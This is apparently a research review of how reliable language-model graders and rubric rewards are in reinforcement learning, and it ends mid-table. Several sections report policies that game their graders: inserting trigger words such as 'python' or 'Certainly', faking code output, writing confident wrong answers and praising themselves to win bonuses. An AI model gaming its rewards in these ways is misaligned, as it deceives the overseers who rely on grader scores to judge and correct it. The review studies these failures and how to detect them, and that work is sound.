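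The study doesn't establish why graders miss rising commitment. Length is an unlikely cause, since both kinds of edit changed it by about 5% and the graders slightly favored longer sentences, which should have narrowed the gap. A more likely reason is that scope edits change explicit words for who, where or how often, while commitment can depend on one small word. Deleting a stated condition counts as raising commitment, but it removes explicit content, and the graders caught it 37.9% of the time. Regrouping the edits this way explained 50% of the variation in sensitivity between edit types, up from 40% with the original grouping. But the researchers tried this only after seeing the results, and there are just seven edit types. The researchers also say in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and commitment in opposite ways, but they had not run that experiment.

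The stability figure is probably too high because the study tested only edits to tone, order and formatting. The researchers had also planned to test padding and harmless elaboration, but dropped them because the three annotators disagreed too often about whether these edits changed a claim.

### Asking again and swapping the order

The simplest test of consistency is to repeat the grading without changing anything. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small graders score each of 300 responses three times with the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's ratings. The responses came from GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, so the result may not apply to current graders and policies.

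A harder test is to show a grader two answers in both orders, which exposes the position bias that repetition misses. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build two measures of self-consistency that need no human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 graders compare every pair in both orders. The first measure is the share of each question's 15 pairs on which the two orders give conflicting results. The second is the smallest number of choices that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking. If a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one choice must be wrong, so the second measure is a lower limit on the number of errors.

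Graders that did worse on these measures also made more errors on two benchmarks with known preferred answers, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. This is good evidence that this kind of consistency is informative. But the 13 graders ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two similar graders. It also doesn't rule out a shared bias, since a grader that ranked answers only by length would get a perfect result on both measures.

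The comparison most relevant to training uses two sets of answers. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, much as all the responses in a GRPO group come from one policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7.2% of pairs in the easy set and 25.0% in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%, although the abstract gives "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases for both leading models. When each grader wrote criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, the first measure fell by 16.1%.

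Rubric graders assess one response at a time, and graders that are consistent in pairwise comparisons may not be consistent when they score single responses. Feng and colleagues also had the graders score answers one at a time, and compared the order of the scores with the pairwise choices. The highest agreement on the hard set was 41.5%.

### Rewording the grader's prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, kept the responses and the graders the same and made trivial changes to the prompt. They added typing errors, inserted line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the responses take the place of students and the versions of the prompt take the place of questions. The model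 estimates the probability that response $j$ receives a score of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

$\theta_j$ is the underlying quality of response $j$ as this grader rates it, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more has a 50% probability, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply prompt version $p$ separates better responses from worse ones.

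Choi and colleagues calculate two measures from the fitted model. For *prompt consistency*, they calculate how widely estimated quality varies among responses with the same score, then how much that spread differs between versions of the prompt. They accept a coefficient of variation below 0.10. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in estimated quality that comes from differences between responses rather than from uncertainty in the estimates. They want it above 0.7.

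None of the seven graders met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o rated the fluency of summaries consistently across prompts (0.06), while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not (0.60). The graders of generated images had the highest marginal reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

Choi and colleagues then compared the graders' scores with human ratings. For text, the correlations for individual scores were about 0.2 to 0.5, and estimated quality generally rose with the human score, though on a different scale. For images, the correlations were close to zero, and in one image-editing task estimated quality didn't rise steadily with the human score. The image graders may have reliably measured something other than what people meant by quality.

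### Three misleading statistics

Choi and colleagues treat a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that marginal reliability also depends on how varied the responses are, so an equally precise grader has lower reliability when the responses are more alike.

Zhu tested three other reliability statistics on answers built so that the correct verdicts were known. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten facts. Zhu assembled 210 answers from random selections of these facts, replacing some of the missing ones with similar sentences that didn't satisfy the checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts, almost always because it accepted a missing fact. It accepted 10.4% of missing facts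 and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

The first statistic, KR-20, measures how far the items on a checklist go together:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of responses that satisfy item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the grader. The second statistic, the dependability index, is a ratio of average squared distances from a pass mark. It is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision because it lies between 0 and 1. The third, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, is a probability, but it concerns whether an answer would also pass on a larger pool of facts, from which the ten are treated as a sample.

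Zhu calculated all three from Haiku's verdicts and again from the correct ones. With a pass mark of five facts, the results were:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free grader |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20 doesn't distinguish the two graders, and the other two statistics are higher for the one that makes mistakes. In Zhu's simulations, making the answers more varied raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the grader's error rate stayed at 4.72%. Errors that cluster in the same responses can raise KR-20 further. Learning about the grader itself requires correct labels, or a design that varies the grader or its prompt.

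The correct labels also showed that five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. However, the test used only one grader, and the answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which makes grading easier than it is with most real rubrics.

### Replacing the grader

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) graded the same responses with four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They used four datasets with reference labels. On LLMBar, whose wrong answers often look appealing, moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's agreement with the reference labels from 46.3% to 61.7%. No later step in size reliably improved agreement, and neither did any step from one MiniMax release to the next. On PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter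 Qwen3 agreed with the labels slightly less often than the smallest one, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

The best grader also differed between datasets. Norman and colleagues likewise found that the rankings of 21 graders changed from one dataset to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. A grader's high agreement with reference judgments on a general benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose it for, say, medical rubrics.

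Yang and colleagues also tested whether eight graders changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. More accurate graders did so less often (a correlation of −0.957), which fits the findings of Feng and colleagues. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

Majority voting over repeated calls barely helped. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%. The Qwen3 models' errors were correlated between calls at 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. Mixing graders from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

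### People as the standard

The experts who serve as a reference often disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each case, physicians, usually two, judged one response against one criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. That puts their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, a little below 0.4. The original HealthBench paper reported agreement between 55% and 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader.

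A grader such as GPT-4.1 can agree with physicians as often as they agree with one another and still be much easier to exploit than a panel of physicians, because the same rate of agreement can come from different kinds of error. Differences in leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. If many physicians graded the responses, much of this disagreement would average out, and a policy couldn't learn one physician's habits. In a training run, a single grader usually gives every verdict, so the policy encounters the same habits thousands of times.

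The odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high when a conversation had missing context or ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer test cases would reduce disagreement somewhat, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variance.

People also disagree more when the answers are alike. When Feng and colleagues gave their comparisons to 20 graduate-level annotators, their judgments in the two orders conflicted on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Comparing the 33.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0% is unfair to people, because different annotators saw the two orders. The human figure therefore measures disagreement between people rather than one grader's disagreement with itself, as Gemini's does.

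The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of grader. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, one automated grader had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another. A grader can also agree with the reference labels more closely than people do. On a set of technical questions, the best grader that Yang and colleagues tested had a kappa of 0.620 with those labels, compared with 0.562 for people. On PandaLM, where people agreed much more closely, the kappa was 0.753 for the grader and 0.920 for people. The grader's higher score on the technical questions reflects noise in the human labels more than its skill.

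Superficial features can also predict human labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a simple predictor using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short runs of letters, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match half. These features may have swayed people, or better answers may have tended to have them. Either way, a grader could reach fairly high reference agreement on such a benchmark without understanding the answers.

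### What fixed responses leave out

None of these responses came from a policy trained to maximize scores from the grader being tested. Agreement is averaged over a particular set of responses, and training changes that set, so an exploitable error can be almost invisible before training. For example, a grader might wrongly credit any response that claims to cover all the key points. If one response in 200 makes that claim, the error lowers agreement with the reference by at most half a percentage point, which few benchmarks could detect.

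Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, come closer to testing this by having a model write responses designed to satisfy a criterion while violating its purpose. They found that high inter-grader agreement does not imply that a rubric is hard to exploit. But their model is given the criterion to exploit, whereas a policy usually has access to neither the rubric nor the grader's reasoning and learns only from rewards. An attack can therefore prove that a weakness exists without showing that a policy would learn to exploit it in training. Fixed responses can also make a grader look worse than it would be in training, if most of its errors are on responses that the policy would never write.

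## Training experiments in which the correct answer is known

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem exactly, so researchers can train a policy on a faulty grader's verdicts and still measure the policy's true accuracy at every step, which isn't possible with medical advice. They can also plant a chosen error in the grader and see whether the policy learns to exploit it.

### Planted errors on arithmetic problems

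Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four responses per problem. Each step used new problems, so the models couldn't memorize answers. When a program checked the answers exactly, accuracy during training rose from roughly 20% to 90% over 500 steps.

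In the other runs, they corrupted the checker's verdicts. To create random errors, they flipped a fixed share of the verdicts on wrong answers or on correct ones. To create systematic errors, they applied a rule, such as accepting every response that contains the word "python". The table shows how often the trained policies solved new problems on a single attempt.

| Error in the checker | Same verdict if asked again | Qwen | OLMo |
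|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | No | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | No | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | No | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | Yes | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are less than 10% off | Yes | 69.2% | 54.3% |
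| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Yes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Yes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the training runs into three kinds of failure. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level of the clean run. In a plateau, it rises and then stops well short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

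The random checkers would do badly on a test of repeat agreement. If a checker accepts half of all wrong answers at random, two runs on the same wrong answer give matching verdicts only half the time. Training on this checker still brought Qwen within 3.4 points of the clean run. The "python" checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but training on it left both policies far less accurate than before.

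In one of the random runs, the errors may have done more than delay learning. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo reached only 80.0%, 13.5 points below the clean run, though it might have caught up with more steps. The overall pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

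When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response earned the full reward, so rewards no longer differed enough to push the policy toward better arithmetic.

With "python", the policy started writing Python code followed by a block of supposed output, rather than just inserting the word. It couldn't run the code, so the number in that block was arbitrary. The checker rewarded this habit every time, and the habit replaced the step-by-step working that had produced correct answers.

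Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage $A^*$ from the correct verdicts, then average it over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its true advantage is +1.73, and each wrong response has a true advantage of −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong responses has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

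To test the idea, they picked about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained one model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
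| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct working. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but if they were rare, the policy tended to drop them before it could benefit from them. The policy trained with "reason step by" eventually repeated its instructions over and over instead of answering.

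The error rate at the start of training predicted little of this. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in about 13% of responses, so the checker initially accepted roughly that share of wrong answers, which gives a $J$ (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) of about 0.85. The policy should have learned almost at full speed according to the analysis of Rad and colleagues, which assumes random errors. OLMo reached 87.4% even with the checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, which had a $J$ of only 0.5.

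Training can go worse with a checker that makes fewer errors. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided rule accepted a range half as wide and so made fewer errors at the start, but training on it went worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the policy toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

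Conditional advantage explains these results better than the error rate does, but it's hard to use in advance because calculating it requires correct verdicts and a known trigger. A developer who had both could fix the grader instead.

### Errors that withhold reward

Systematic errors did much less harm when they withheld reward. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker, the policy stopped using the marker and kept learning.

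A more extreme checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo used repetitive English words that the language-detection software failed to recognize as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A response that avoids this checker's error still has to be correct to earn a reward, whereas a response containing "python" earns one even if it is wrong.

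This tolerance has limits. If a checker rejected every answer on a subject, the policy would earn no reward and learn nothing from questions on that subject. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the harm of answering in the wrong language, since someone who asks a question in English rarely wants the answer in Chinese.

### Making an error less repeatable

In further runs, Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work inconsistently. When it worked every time, training had collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training slowed substantially but did not collapse permanently. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100 and ended somewhat below normal. When the trigger worked half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and training was close to normal.

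Two gradings of the same wrong "python" answer would match 100%, 68% and 50% of the time in these three cases. So the policy became better as the checker became less consistent on these answers. Plateaus from the other triggers also became less severe as the triggers became less reliable.

This test changes the average reward as well as repeatability, because a trigger that works less often earns less. When the trigger works 80% of the time, a wrong "python" answer earns 0.8 on average, while Qwen could eventually earn about 0.86 by doing the sums properly. That may be why its accuracy recovered. If so, repeatability did harm by raising the average reward for cheating.

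A repeatable error can also be hard to exploit. In some runs the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The policies had trouble producing answers within most of these ranges, and the error usually caused only a delay. Whether an error does harm also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the two main policies had no effect on it.

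Access to correct verdicts helped, but in most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. With the exact checker on one step in ten, learning came late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the exact checker on every second step.

### Repeatable errors that nobody planted

Sets of unit tests for code resemble rubrics, because each test is a yes-or-no criterion and the reward can be the share of tests passed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for that group of responses. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about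 two, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

Random errors did more damage when they differed between responses to the same problem. At a 10% error rate, errors applied separately to each response or test result lowered the best score by about four points, compared with less than one point for errors shared by all responses to a problem. Most of these settings had only one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues point out that their random errors don't imitate a grader's persistent blind spots.

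They also had language models predict the test results, which is closer to how a rubric grader judges criteria. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the tests were actually run. There was only one run per grader, and the graders differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made.

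A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time it is used. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the keys of mathematics problems with wrong answers written by the policy's base model. Of these supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% turned out to be correct or impossible to rule out. With those removed, training entirely on wrong keys left accuracy on MATH-500 nine points below training on correct keys and no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. Earlier researchers had concluded from the unfiltered data that wrong keys do little harm.

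The damage from wrong keys grew gradually, from 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Zhu and Kang object that randomly flipped rewards are a poor model of checkers that always return the same verdict. They also trained models to write database queries using 600 examples, 62% of which contained human errors, and accuracy was 5% to 12% lower than with corrected examples.

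By contrast, the coding experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found little harm from consistent grading errors. Three small models were trained for 400 steps on unit tests that accepted the same incorrect programs every time. In the main comparison, these weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than a much larger set of tests did. Yet on new problems, the policy trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained on the larger set, and the data were inconsistent with a loss of more than about 0.75 points.

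The policy had little to exploit. Correct and incorrect programs that passed the tests got the same reward, so the reward did not favor the incorrect ones. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. On the task where these errors were most persistent, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different. Writing "python" worked on every problem, but a bug that passes one task's tests usually gets no reward on another.

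### Small policies against frozen graders

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used language models as graders and planted no errors. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The grader, whose weights stayed fixed throughout, saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key, and judged whether the final answer was correct.

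The reward came from the probabilities that the grader gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The grader didn't sample an answer, so the same solution should have earned practically the same reward every time. Wang didn't measure repeat agreement, but it must have been close to perfect for every grader, so it can't explain why some were much worse to train on than others.

The table shows the smaller policy's results with each of seven graders, at the start and after 150 steps, averaged over two to four runs per grader. AUC is the probability that the grader scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measured on the policy's own answers before training. The fooled fraction compares the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts late in training with the share at the start. It is 0 if the share has not changed and 1 if the grader now accepts every wrong answer.

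| Grader | AUC | Answers accepted | True accuracy | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
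| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader, for example, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was succeeding.

Even accuracy on the training samples could be misleading. It rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings of policy and grader. In the four of these that Wang examined, accuracy rose mostly because the policy's random samples had moved closer to the answer it was already most likely to give, and that answer was correct about as often as before.

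To check whether accuracy stayed flat because the training method was too weak to teach such small models, Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the graders was due to the graders. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the best grader is weak evidence about that grader. The falls in its accuracy under other graders are stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed at about 0.32 with the answer key.

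Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true interval is wider because several pairings share a grader or a policy. Graders that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less often. AUC is only a rough guide, since three graders with AUCs between 0.829 and 0.844 had fooled fractions ranging from 0.67 to 0.85. Still, AUC is a form of reference agreement, and unlike repeat agreement, it helped predict the outcome.

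The policies had learned to write short, confident solutions that a grader without the answer key would accept. The accepted wrong answers contained no special phrases that trigger acceptance by themselves. One takes several correct steps, then adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41. In Wang's analysis of 220 of these answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan for solving the problem (127), followed by an arithmetic slip (54).

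### Planted biases in a rubric grader

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but researchers can still add a known bias to the reward and track it separately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) does this in an environment called CHERRL. Qwen3.5-27B gives each response an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. It also checks separately for one feature the researchers chose to reward, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the sum.

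The planted features were certain words, a warm or blessing tone, a rigid format, and praise for the response itself. The researchers tested each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. Six of the eight runs reached that point. The benchmark in the table is HealthBench for the first three runs and IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the others.

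| Training data | Planted feature | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score (without bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| HealthBench | Words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| VerInstruct | Words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 (33.3) |
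| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 (33.3) |

The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the feature was more common in responses with a good rubric score and below 1 if it was less common. On both datasets, features with a higher odds ratio took hold earlier, presumably because training reinforced them along with good answers. This fits the arithmetic results on conditional advantage, though there were only six runs. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but was followed by the lowest scores.

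In the two remaining runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced the feature by chance too rarely to discover the bonus. On VerInstruct, the policy did find the format feature, but its use spread slowly. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

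They also built an agent to find the start of exploitation from the training logs. It had access to prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late responses, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often that shortcut appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it became much more common. The agent detected all six cases, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at each checkpoint separately missed three. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

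### From sums to open-ended rubrics

The arithmetic runs probably overstate how completely one error can ruin training with a rubric, because in those runs a trigger earned the whole reward. On the bicarbonate question, a response wrongly credited for the explanation gains 4 points out of 15, and the other criteria still separate good responses from bad ones. But if all the responses to a prompt do equally well on the other criteria, those 4 points determine the entire advantage. A habit such as claiming to have covered every key point might also earn undeserved credit on several criteria at once.

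CHERRL is closer to real rubric training, but its bonus is large, at a third of the highest possible reward. With a bonus of 0.3, exploitation of the planted words on HealthBench began at step 133 instead of step 91. The reference rubric score also comes from a language model. On a sample of responses, it differed from the scores given by two of the researchers by 0.095 on average.

Wang's graders made natural errors, but they had a harder job than many rubric graders. A grader without the answer key has to solve a word problem to tell whether an answer is right, but it only has to read a response to tell whether it recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. Graders may therefore be harder to fool when they check specific criteria than when they judge correctness in general, though a criterion such as "explains the reasoning clearly" may offer no such advantage.

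Most of the evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. On math problems, a better answer key or checker removes errors in the reward, but with a rubric, even a perfect grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out.

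## Training runs that change only the grader

When a task has no answer key, the most direct way to compare graders is to repeat the same training run with each one and see which produces the best policy. Two papers from 2024 did this with reward models, which score whole responses without a rubric. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so repeat agreement was perfect for every grader and can't explain why some policies turned out better than others.

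### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They reversed a different share of the preference labels for each one, so the ten disagreed with one another to varying degrees. Each reward model then took a turn as the standard of true quality while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 pairs. Accuracy was how often the substitute and the standard preferred the same response on RewardBench. For policy quality, they calculated how much of the possible improvement survived when a policy trained on the substitute:

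$$\text{share kept} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{standard}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average score that the standard gives to a policy's responses, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, and the other two policies were each trained on one of the reward models. A value of 1 means training on the substitute lost nothing.

The rank correlation between accuracy and the share kept was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 for training with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, though 0.61 would usually count as moderate. Even so, equally accurate reward models could produce policies of quite different quality. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate tests would be.

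If the substitutes had differed from the standard only by random noise, accuracy would have predicted the outcome well. Suppose a substitute's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and let $\lambda$ be the share of its variance that comes from the true score. When optimization raises the substitute's score by one point, the true score then rises by $\lambda$ points on average. Accuracy $a$ on random pairs of responses determines this share:

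$$\lambda = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

At an accuracy of 0.75, half of any gain is real, and at 0.9, about 90% of it is. Some of the reward models did not fit this curve. True quality hardly declined as optimization continued when one reward model was the standard, but with another as the standard, it declined noticeably under nearly every substitute, including some with similar accuracy. Random noise of this kind can't make true quality decline, so the declines suggest systematic errors.

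Wen and colleagues also found that, for PPO, accuracy predicted policy quality best when the test pairs compared very good responses with middling ones. This makes sense because an improving policy writes more responses near the top of the scale, and it fits the emphasis on the best responses in *Chasing the Tail*. Taking the test responses from the model they later trained made little difference.

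Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. To get a range of accuracies, they saved reward models at many points during training, from 2 steps to several thousand. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for judging relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these reward models to train T5 models, which are small by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Three other reward models scored the finished policies.

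Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models gave rewards better suited to each task and kept training more stable. But the pattern differed by task. For relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one. Its rewards were higher and less varied for factuality, and lower but more varied for completeness.

The result is also weak evidence. The reward models that scored the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best ones being tested, so their scores could easily have failed to show an advantage of higher accuracy. Each task also had many moderately accurate reward models and only one that was the most accurate, so a moderately accurate one would usually have produced the top score even if accuracy made no difference. The paper's settings list a single random seed, which makes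 it more likely that the top score was due to chance.

### Why such comparisons are rare

Each grader in a comparison needs its own full training run. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a test that takes less compute, in which each grader picks the best of eight responses in a tournament and a stronger model evaluates the winners. But a tournament only measures how well a grader selects among finished responses. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted selection results better than training results, and Razin and colleagues proved that selection doesn't depend on reward spread. A grader that wins the tournament could therefore still train a poor policy.

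With rubric graders too, closer agreement with the reference doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Qwen3-14B grader agreed more closely with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, when it used rubrics that the stronger model had written. Policies trained with this grader still learned to exploit it, earning high scores from it but not from gpt-oss-120b.

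### Changing the format of the verdicts

The most informative study of rubric graders, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured reference agreement, repeat agreement and policy quality together. It combined two small policies (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B), two graders (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B) and training data from two fields (medicine and science), for a total of eight settings. The study evaluated each trained policy on two tests, so every change to the grading produced 16 comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers against each test's rubrics.

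In the usual format, the grader checks one criterion per call, writes a short critique and then returns true or false. The researchers changed one part of it at a time. They tested the graders on responses that the policies had written during training, which avoids one weakness of fixed benchmarks. The reference verdict was the majority vote of three larger models. To measure repeat agreement, they asked for each verdict five times and compared all ten pairs of verdicts.

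The table compares each change with the usual format. The last column counts only clear differences, where the ranges of one standard deviation around the two average scores, calculated over repeated runs, don't overlap.

| Change | Repeat agreement | Policy score higher / lower | Clearly higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 7 of 8 settings | 10 / 6 | 4 / 1 |
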